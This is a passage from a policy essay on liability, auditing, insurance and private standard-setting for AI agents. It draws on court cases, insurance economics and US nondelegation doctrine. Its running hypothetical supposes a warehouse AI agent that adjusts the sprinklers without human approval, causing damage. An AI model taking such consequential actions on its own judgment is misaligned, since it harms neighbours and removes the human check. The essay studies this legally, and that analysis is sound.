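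Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine an agent's goals, predictions and safeguards, and to map how each developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user contributed to what it did. In the warehouse case, the map might show that the deployer had told the agent to minimise water damage, that the agent had assessed whether the alarms were real, and that nobody had required human approval before it adjusted the sprinklers. The instructions and the missing approval are good evidence because they reflect people's choices. The agent's predictions are weaker evidence because they may show what the model calculated but not what its developer could have foreseen, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision.

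Another approach is to treat the deployer like an employer. Employers have to pay for their employees' careless acts at work even if the managers did nothing wrong. A night watchman who shut off the sprinklers during a fire would have been negligent, so his employer would be liable. If the same rule covered AI agents, the neighbours wouldn't need to prove that anyone at the warehouse company was careless.

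The Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out a problem with this approach. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent has no legal duty to breach. The article proposes that the law give agents duties without giving them rights. Courts could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but the article argues that this comparison will work less well as agents copy themselves, erase their memories or deal with hundreds of people at once.

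The comparison with a watchman works well enough for sprinklers, but it is harder to say whose employee the agent would be. The warehouse company gave the agent its tasks, while the developer shaped its behaviour and may be able to change it overnight with an update. A rule that always held the deployer liable would be simple for victims to use. However, unless the deployer could recover some of the damages from the developer, the developer would have less reason to fix faults that only the developer could fix.

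### Certifiers and standards bodies

An auditor normally has a contract with the company it certifies but not with the public. Courts disagree about whether an auditor also owes a duty of care to outsiders.

In August 1984 William Snyder had heart surgery in Paterson, New Jersey, and contracted HIV from a transfusion (vLex's *Snyder v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*). The blood came from a member of the American Association of Blood Banks, which wrote the industry's standards and inspected its members. Snyder argued that the association should have recommended more screening of blood and donors. A jury found it 30% liable, and in 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the result. The court's reasons included that the association had dominated standard-setting for years and that blood banks, hospitals and patients relied on it (Justia's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*).

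A California appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), which concerned the same association in the same period. The court held that the association owed no duty and would not have breached one anyway. Reed Smith (2000) explains that foreseeability was the plaintiff's biggest obstacle. Blood banks had no test for HIV itself until 1985, and experts disagreed about how serious the danger was. AI auditors could face similar disputes because they have to decide which dangers to test for before the field agrees on them.

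A body that vouches for a particular product is usually easier to sue than one that only writes a general standard. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because it had encouraged the public to rely on the seal and had profited from it. California courts are stricter when the victim has lost only money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that investors generally can't sue a company's financial auditor for ordinary negligence. The warehouse's neighbours would therefore have a better claim against the AI auditor than people who had invested in the warehouse company.

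#### The breast-implant cases

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. EU law required an assessment of the company's quality system before it could sell the implants, and it had paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to carry this out. The manufacturer went into liquidation in 2010, so injured women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

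One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in the German courts. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the implants or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because she hadn't shown that TÜV Rheinland had ignored any such evidence. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found the company negligent in a case brought by other women.

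#### Would liability drive auditors away?

The company under examination pays the auditor, so without liability the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. Liability gives the auditor something to lose if it approves an unsafe system, and gives victims another source of compensation when the developer and deployer can't pay.

An audit fee is small compared with the possible damage. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its carelessness will contribute to a $10 billion catastrophe. If it would be liable for 20% of the loss, its expected liability is $2 million, four times its fee. A large firm would refuse the work or charge much more. A small firm with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $5,000. Unlimited liability could therefore leave the work to the auditors least able to compensate victims.

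Experience in other industries is mixed. The blood banks' association and TÜV Rheinland both survived their lawsuits and still certify, but they were large, established bodies, while many organisations that evaluate AI models are small nonprofits. After the implant scandal, the EU tightened its rules for bodies that certify medical devices. The number of these bodies fell sharply and manufacturers complained of long delays, although the stricter rules probably contributed more to this than the fear of lawsuits did.

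*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, designed to avoid leaving a gap in liability. It also proposes an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation could deter a firm with too few assets to worry about damages.

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance suggest how courts could limit the auditor's duty. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception. An auditor that openly offered a low level of assurance shouldn't be liable for missing a well-hidden lie, but it should be liable for ignoring a failed test in the company's own files. This is close to the rule in *Schmitt*. Brundage and colleagues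 also want audit findings to lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. If the warehouse company had connected its agent to the sprinklers after the audit, the auditor could say that its certificate no longer applied.

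## Can insurers make companies follow safety standards?

The warehouse company's neighbours could sue the careless auditor only after the fire, but an insurer that expects to pay for such a fire can demand better safeguards beforehand and refuse to cover a company that won't adopt them. An insurer's influence depends on liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) criticised a draft report from California's working group on frontier AI for suggesting that insurance could work without liability.

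Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm overall only if its demands prevent more harm than this carelessness causes.

### From the application to the claim

Suppose a deployer sells an AI agent that maintains hospitals' computer systems, and wants $50 million of liability cover. The insurer will probably start with a questionnaire. It might ask whether the agent can delete patient records without a person's approval, and whether an auditor has certified the agent under a private standard. It might also hire specialists to attack the agent. It can then refuse to insure the deployer, charge less for a certified agent, or sell cover only for certified ones.

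The policy can require the deployer to keep its certificate, report serious faults and allow audits. It can make the deployer pay the first $1 million of each claim (the deductible), so the deployer still has some reason to prevent small accidents. It can also exclude particular risks, such as connecting the agent to life-support machines. Most policies last a year, so the insurer can tighten its conditions or refuse to renew much sooner than a legislature could amend a law.

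An insurer can also refuse to pay if a company misstated its safeguards when it applied for the policy. In 2022 Travelers went to court over a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only for its firewall. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. In California, even an innocent misstatement can lead to a policy being canceled this way if it was material to the insurer's decision.

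A company that breaks a condition later may be better protected. Under England's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally can't rely on a broken safety condition if the policyholder shows that the breach couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that happened. For example, an insurer couldn't use a late audit of the agent's privacy controls to avoid paying for an unrelated power failure. Some US states have similar rules.

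### When the discount is too small

Suppose the insurer charges 0.5% of the $50 million without certification and 0.2% with it, and meeting the standard costs the deployer $400,000 a year.

| Annual cost | Not certified | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Meeting the standard | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $500,000 |

Certification saves $150,000 in premiums but still leaves the deployer $250,000 worse off. Even free insurance wouldn't make up the difference. At the example's rates, the deployer would need more than $133 million of cover for the discount to cover the cost of meeting the standard. Those rates are realistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for insurance against technology companies' professional mistakes.

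A customer could change the result by buying only from certified suppliers. If a hospital chain did this and its contract earned the deployer more than $250,000 a year in profit, the deployer should get certified. Trout says large businesses already expect their AI suppliers to have general liability and cyber insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks.

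A customer or law that requires only insurance doesn't make the deployer follow the standard, because the deployer could still buy the uncertified policy for $250,000. Either the requirement has to include certification, or insurers have to refuse to cover uncertified deployers.

#### Adding a $10 billion loss

If the agent shut down hospitals across the country and caused $10 billion of harm, the policy would pay $50 million, or 0.5% of the loss. The deployer would have to pay the rest until it went bankrupt, and the victims would bear whatever was left unpaid. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the damages for an AI system that killed a million people would exhaust any plausible policy.

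The insurer has little reason to care about most of the $10 billion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 a year and the standard halves it, the standard prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, which alone is more than the $400,000 it costs. But the insurer's expected payout for this accident falls only from $5,000 to $2,500, so the reduced risk justifies a discount of at most $2,500. The rest of the $150,000 discount must come from lower expected payouts for smaller accidents. An insurer could therefore give a larger discount for a standard that prevents routine billing errors than for one that prevents a national disaster.

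### What insurers cover now

Many existing policies cover AI without mentioning it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that this "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. An insurer that hasn't thought about AI won't have set any safety conditions for it. US courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, so a deployer may well have cover that its insurer never meant to sell.

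Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a far wider exclusion for some other policies, which applies to almost any claim involving the use of AI.

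An exclusion doesn't reward safety, because a careful hospital loses the same cover as a careless one. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, citing how nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication normal. But those insurers required it as a condition of cover, so AI exclusions will have a similar effect only if insurers restore cover for companies that meet a standard.

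Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. For years, a few have guaranteed that a system will perform a narrow task as promised. Trout, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the start-ups Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) among those competing to help insurers price AI risk and offer dedicated cover. Trout and colleagues describe the cover available so far as inconsistent and at an early stage.

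#### A standard written for insurance

AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents used in business. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and an agent must reach set scores in quarterly outside tests to keep its certificate. AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards against invented answers, for example, such as filters that check answers against source material. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for which Anthropic obtained certification, doesn't mention invented answers.

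This makes AIUC-1 much more useful to an insurer that wants to compare two agents. But most of the published case for it comes from people with a stake in it. Trout and two other contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work for AIUC, a conflict the paper discloses. AIUC's founders wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Trout. AIUC-1 only appeared in 2025, so there is no long claims record to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

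AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A deployer can get a certificate for its hospital agent without anyone checking whether the model's developer followed its own safety framework.

#### How developers insure themselves

Developers disclose little about their insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and discussed creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company.

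Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive can set aside money for claims, but that ownership makes it poorly suited to inspecting its parent's safety practices. Charging the parent a higher premium gives it little reason to improve, because the money stays within the same corporate group.

By Trout's estimate, no company seems to have more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total, and policies almost always exclude war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions overlap heavily with the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent. SB 53 doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't focus on making developers liable for harm, as Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

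### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why this mostly didn't happen.

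Cyber insurers had poor data, because companies kept many attacks secret and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took the industry by surprise. Insurers also found it hard to judge an individual company's security. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might still pay the same premium.

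The lawsuits that insurers were paying for made the data worse. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that insurers may avoid collecting detailed accounts of incidents because they fear giving evidence to victims' lawyers. An insurer can reduce its costs by making attacks harder to sue over instead of preventing them, but this doesn't make anyone safer.

Trout gives the industry more credit. In 2017, the year of the global WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premium income, even though NotPetya alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses. This suggests that they priced their total risk quite well, but an insurer can do that without knowing which of its customers are careful. Trout concedes that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers priced the risk of individual companies.

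AI insurers face many of the same problems. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so insurers may learn little about this year's agents from last year's claims. They propose relying on tests instead. For example, an insurer can test an agent in thousands of simulated hospital emergencies before paying any claims. This addresses the shortage of data better than another questionnaire would, although the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones.

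### What happened with nuclear insurance

In the 1950s, US electricity companies wouldn't build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers didn't want to sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring plants to have insurance, directing liability for accidents to their operators, and committing the government to pay for losses that private insurers couldn't. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

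Private insurance now covers about $500 million per nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every US reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act caps liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for weaknesses it finds. According to Trout, its ratings tend to agree with the findings of the government's nuclear regulator and with the industry's mostly private safety index. So ANI seems able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which cyber insurers struggled to do with companies. It is much harder to tell how much its surcharges made plants safer, because the government also licenses and inspects every reactor.

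Insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual incidents that came closer to the premium-based figure. But premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought accidents less likely than their prices implied.

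Sharing the cost of accidents didn't immediately make nuclear operators police one another. Congress added a shared layer of insurance in 1975, but operators set up an effective body to oversee one another's safety only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Trout thinks the delay occurred because operators pay into the shared layer only after an accident.

### Do insurers reduce harm or just price it?

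Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the best-known case that insurers can do a regulator's job. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of their 2012 paper, they argue that good rules require expensive information. Government regulators, they say, have no special advantage in getting it and aren't paid for their performance, while an insurer sees claims from many companies and loses money if it misjudges their risks.

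Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think this is too optimistic. They believe most of what insurers do about safety only limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A deductible, for example, makes a company more careful than full insurance would, but not more careful than it would be with no insurance. They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention. If one insurer pays for research that makes hospitals' AI agents safer, a rival that didn't pay for it can charge the same hospitals less.

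The evidence supports each side in different settings. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied underground fuel tanks in Michigan, where private insurance replaced a state fund that paid to clean up leaks. Insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that pollution fell after Texas required oil and gas producers to guarantee they could pay to clean up their wells, and that about 5% of producers left the industry. But Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs of moral hazard among Chinese companies with pollution insurance. US insurers that cover discrimination claims have mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued.

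The Michigan result compares insurance with a public fund that didn't charge riskier companies more, so it doesn't show that insured companies are safer than uninsured ones. The Texas result is more relevant to AI because it concerns companies that could otherwise have left the public to cover costs that the companies couldn't pay.

Insurers have also helped create standards that outlasted their involvement. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and insurers came to require its mark informally as a condition of cover. Doctors later used insurers' records of malpractice claims to find out why patients died under anaesthetic and to write safer procedures. Trout and colleagues credit this work with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. In both cases, a specialist body used insurers' knowledge to write detailed, practical rules.

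#### Trout's conditions

According to Trout, whether insurers are likely to do more good than harm depends partly on how badly companies behave without them. If a product often injures its buyers, buyers will complain or leave, so insurers can add little. Insurers can add much more where a rare disaster would hurt outsiders, because competition, overconfidence and short-term thinking lead companies to neglect such risks.

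The insurer must also be able and willing to act. Trout expects the best results under these conditions:

- The insurer covers a few large companies with high limits, so that it is worth studying each one closely.
- It specialises in the industry, or the companies it covers own it together (a mutual).
- It faces little competition, so rivals can't take the benefit of its safety research.
- Liability is clear and fairly strict, so that preventing harm is a better investment than hiring lawyers to contest blame.

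The last two conditions are connected. Courts consider industry practice in negligence cases, so a single insurer that covered every developer might prefer them all to keep the same mediocre safety standards, because one developer's improvement could make the others look careless. Strict liability would remove that incentive. However, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, warns in an abstract on LexBlog that broad strict liability would often compensate victims for injuries their own health insurance already covers, and that consumers would pay for this through higher prices.

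The current AI insurance market meets few of these conditions. Insurers exclude most of the catastrophes where Trout expects them to improve safety most. They compete instead to cover everyday failures at many deployers, where Trout expects the least improvement.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

Trout would require the few frontier developers to each buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Policies couldn't exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Insurers would need a strong credit rating, and developers couldn't use captives (insurers owned by the company they insure). Trout hopes that developers would respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government would make insurers create a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

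Others have also proposed compulsory cover. Weil wants it alongside strict liability and punitive damages. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The European Commission left this requirement out of its now-abandoned AI Liability Directive. California already requires companies that test driverless cars to prove they can pay $5 million in damages, but lets them use a bond or self-insurance instead of an insurance policy. Trout's ban on captives would rule out that kind of alternative.

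Insurers have told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout a year for a few hundred million dollars of this cover, and that few would sell much more than $500 million. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. But if five developers each paid that much into a mutual, it would collect $1 billion a year, and a single full claim would use up two years of premiums. The nuclear scheme can draw on more than 90 reactors, but a mutual with so few members would need large reserves or outside backing from the start.

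A mutual insurer would also let rival developers set one another's safety conditions, which carries the antitrust risks of any such agreement between competitors. Trout thinks a well-designed mandate could protect the developers from antitrust liability, but Congress would need to state that protection clearly.

#### When everyone claims at once

Insurance works best when accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer charges each of 1,000 deployers $100,000 a year for $50 million of cover, and each deployer has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a full claim. The insurer collects $100 million a year and expects to pay out $50 million. If the claims are independent, the chance that it will owe more than $250 million in a year is about 1 in 1,700.

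But Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. If 300 of the insurer's customers used the same model and one defect led them all to file claims, the insurer would owe $15 billion, or 150 years of premiums.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model until they understand those failures better. This would protect insurers, but it would leave the seller of the hospital agent uninsured against a danger it can't fix. It would also give deployers' insurers less reason to press developers for safer models. A compulsory policy for the developer could fill that gap, although $2 billion would cover only a small part of a $15 billion accident.

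Governments may have to cover the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. Congress agreed in 2002 to share future losses so that insurers would cover it again. Trout and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI. But unless the government charged developers according to their risk, they would get cheap protection and have less reason to be careful.

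Compulsory cover also weakens an insurer's most severe penalty, which is refusing to pay a claim. If an insurer could refuse because a developer had ignored its safety standard, the victims would lose the protection the law was meant to give them. Motor insurance laws in many countries deal with this by making the insurer pay the victim first and then letting it recover the money from the driver. The same rule could work for a rich developer, but the insurer would recover very little from a bankrupt one.

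#### Who collects the data

Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer that governments regulate AI companies directly, starting with compulsory audits, tests and reports of harm. They accept that regulators will also struggle to judge AI systems. Trout replies that both regulators and insurers lack this expertise, since most of it is inside the AI companies, and that a mutual insurer could borrow the companies' engineers.

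Trout and colleagues also want governments to require reports of severe AI incidents, because insurers can't learn much from accidents that companies keep secret. This can take years if governments wait for the market. Congress didn't pass a general law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Department of Homeland Security asked insurers for help with cybersecurity.

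## How far can governments give legal force to standards written by private bodies?

A government can apply a private standard to everyone, whereas an insurer can demand it only of companies that want insurance. But the government may then be letting unelected people write part of the law. Whether it can lawfully do this depends on how it uses the standard.

### From guidance to private regulators

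Suppose a nonprofit called the Chatbot Standards Board publishes a safety test for medical chatbots. A legislature could use the test in any of these ways, from weakest to strongest:

| What the legislature does | Position of a developer that ignores the test | Risk of an unlawful delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the test as guidance | Breaks no law, though a jury may ask why it skipped the test | None |
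| Creates a safe harbour for developers that pass | Keeps its ordinary liability | Usually low |
| Presumes that developers that pass have met a legal duty | Must show in some other way that it met the duty | Usually low |
| Copies the current version into law | Breaks the law | Low |
| Adopts all future versions automatically | Breaks the law, even if the Board added the rule last week | Substantial in some states |
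| Lets the Board make and enforce rules | Faces penalties from the Board itself | High, unless an agency controls the Board |

Delegation here means handing governmental power to someone else. Guidance hands over none, because developers are free to ignore it.

A safe harbour gives a company full or partial protection from liability if it meets a stated standard. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A business whose security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed standards has a defence to tort claims over a data breach. When a standard changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. A standards body can therefore change who gets the defence without a vote in Ohio's legislature, but a business doesn't break the law by failing to meet the revised standard.

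Under a presumption of compliance, the legislature itself writes the duty, such as making chatbots reasonably safe for patients. Passing the Board's test is one accepted way to meet that duty, but a regulator can still try to prove that the developer did not meet it.

Legislators keep the most control when they copy a particular version of a standard into law, because they can read it before they vote. But the text soon goes out of date. In the early 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration turned many private standards into law, and some of its rules still refer to documents that the standards bodies replaced decades ago. AIUC-1, the AI agent standard that insurers can use, changes every quarter. At that rate, a law that copied it in January 2027 would be eight versions behind by January 2029.

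Automatic adoption avoids this problem but lets a private body change the law. In 1996 Pennsylvania tied some injured workers' benefits to the "most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association, which was then in its fourth edition. A doctor later used the sixth edition to rate Mary Ann Protz's knee injury as a 10% impairment, below the 50% she needed to keep her total disability status. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down the rule because the legislature had given the association unchecked control over the formula. The following year legislators passed a new law that named the sixth edition.

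### The federal limit on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine is the US constitutional principle that government may not give private parties unsupervised governmental power. Two Supreme Court cases about coal define its basic outline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

A 1935 federal law let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that would also bind smaller companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that letting businesses regulate their competitors violated the smaller companies' right to due process.

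Congress then changed the law so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The producers were as self-interested as before, but the commission now made the final decision.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows that an agency may need to do little more than approve a private body's work to give it legal force. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms carriers to subsidise phone and internet service. A private nonprofit company estimates the costs and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set the charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court thought it was enough that the company's figures had no force until the FCC approved them, "regardless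 of how freely" it gave that approval. It also noted that the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections.

#### Who punishes the jockeys?

Enforcement by private bodies is less settled, and the main dispute is about horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety and to punish people who break them. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. Originally, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the 2020 Act, and couldn't rewrite the rules itself. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave the FTC too little control. Within six weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change or abolish the Authority's rules,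 and the Fifth Circuit has since accepted the rule-making part of the scheme.

On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held for a second time that the Authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*). The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and go to court without asking the FTC. Anyone it punishes can appeal to an FTC judge and then ask the Commission itself to review the case, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the Commission suspends it. One of the court's reasons was that a person facing an expensive investigation might settle before the FTC saw the case.

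The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. The court relied on the FTC's right to review penalties and its power to make new rules, which could require the Authority to ask permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, they had to show that it had no valid use. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one. The Authority decides from a video that a jockey struck a horse too often, and the FTC reviews the penalty by watching the same video. Such review works well when the evidence is a video, but the FTC can't so easily undo the effects of months of searches and subpoenas.

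In August 2026 the federal government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The Congressional Research Service listed both requests as pending on 8 September. The Court's decision could determine how much enforcement power Congress may give to a private AI regulator.

#### Is there really such a doctrine?

Judges often treat private delegations as forbidden in themselves. Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, argues that they have merged several rules, none of which singles out private parties:

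- Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can let others fill in details if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Volokh finds that the Supreme Court has never used this rule to strike down a private delegation and has upheld at least four.
- Anyone who exercises significant federal authority on a continuing basis must be appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.
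- Due process forbids people to use public power over others when they stand to profit from the result. On Volokh's reading, this was the real problem in *Carter Coal*, and a public judge who is paid out of the fines he imposes would violate the same rule.

After Volokh wrote, the Supreme Court examined in *Consumers' Research* whether a private company was subordinate to an agency, so lower courts are unlikely to abandon the doctrine soon. But Volokh's distinctions are still useful to someone drafting a law, because each problem has a different solution. For instance, if a standards body's members would profit from excluding rivals, changing the board might help, but clearer instructions from Congress wouldn't address the problem.

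The Appointments Clause could be the hardest requirement for an AI standards body to satisfy. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a private body with governmental power need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. Usually, the president nominates these officers and the Senate confirms them. Engineers willing to join a technical committee might not want to go through that process, and a president could fill the board with political allies.

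#### State rules

The doctrines that divide power within the federal government don't bind the states. States must still respect due process, and they can have nondelegation rules of their own, as Pennsylvania does.

Texas has a demanding test for delegating government power to private bodies. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), its Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a program to eradicate an insect pest. The court considered, among other things, whether a state agency reviewed the foundation's actions, whether the growers who had to pay were represented, and whether the people in charge had a financial interest.

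California has been more permissive. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), its Supreme Court allowed a proposed ordinance tying Alhambra firefighters' pay to pay in Los Angeles. The ordinance settled the basic policy, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. An AI standard has a similar safeguard against needless cost if the companies that write it must also follow it. That safeguard is much weaker against standards that are too lenient or that cost small rivals more than they cost the companies that wrote them.

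### A private regulator for AI

Developers and legislators have shown interest in an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

If Congress let the Chatbot Standards Board decide which medical chatbots companies may sell, with no agency overseeing it, a court would almost certainly strike down the law. The case against the law would be even stronger if large developers controlled the Board, because they could keep smaller rivals' products off the market.

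If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve every rule and could rewrite it, the Board's role in making rules would probably be lawful, even if the FDA nearly always agreed with the Board.

Frazier worries that this kind of supervision would take away a private regulator's main advantage, its speed. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. It greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after weaknesses in self-regulation became clear, and Frazier expects an AI regulator to follow the same path. The risk of delay seems smaller for routine technical updates, since *Consumers' Research* would let the FDA approve them quickly. Approving everything without reading it might be constitutional, but it wouldn't protect patients from a bad rule.

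Blocking a product is more difficult. If the Board's ban took effect at once and the FDA needed 60 days to overturn it, a developer that lost $5 million in sales each day would lose $300 million even if its chatbot was safe. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have effectively put the broker out of business. The Board could instead recommend a ban and the FDA could decide within, say, ten days. The FDA would also need its own power to suspend a chatbot immediately, because a chatbot that gives fatal advice could kill patients during those ten days.

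Frazier proposes a similar division of work, in which private bodies would do research, write standards, test models and carry out audits. A federal agency would decide whether to compel disclosure, impose penalties or exclude a developer from the market, or would at least review such decisions before they took effect. Frazier wants several specialised private bodies instead of one AI regulator, and an agency that already knows the field would supervise each body. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency would oversee the body for hacking risks.

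This division fits the case law well, but it would be awkward for general-purpose models because the same model might help with both hacking and biological weapons and so fall under several bodies. Frazier also acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body, and would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set a minimum standard for all of them.

### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

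A government can avoid most of these constitutional problems by making certification voluntary and rewarding developers that obtain it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes the best-known plan of this kind. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that failed to do its job.

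Under the plan, the developer would know the standard in advance instead of learning it from a jury after an accident. Specialists could update the standard without waiting for a legislature. The developer would also have a reason to accept safeguards that no law requires.

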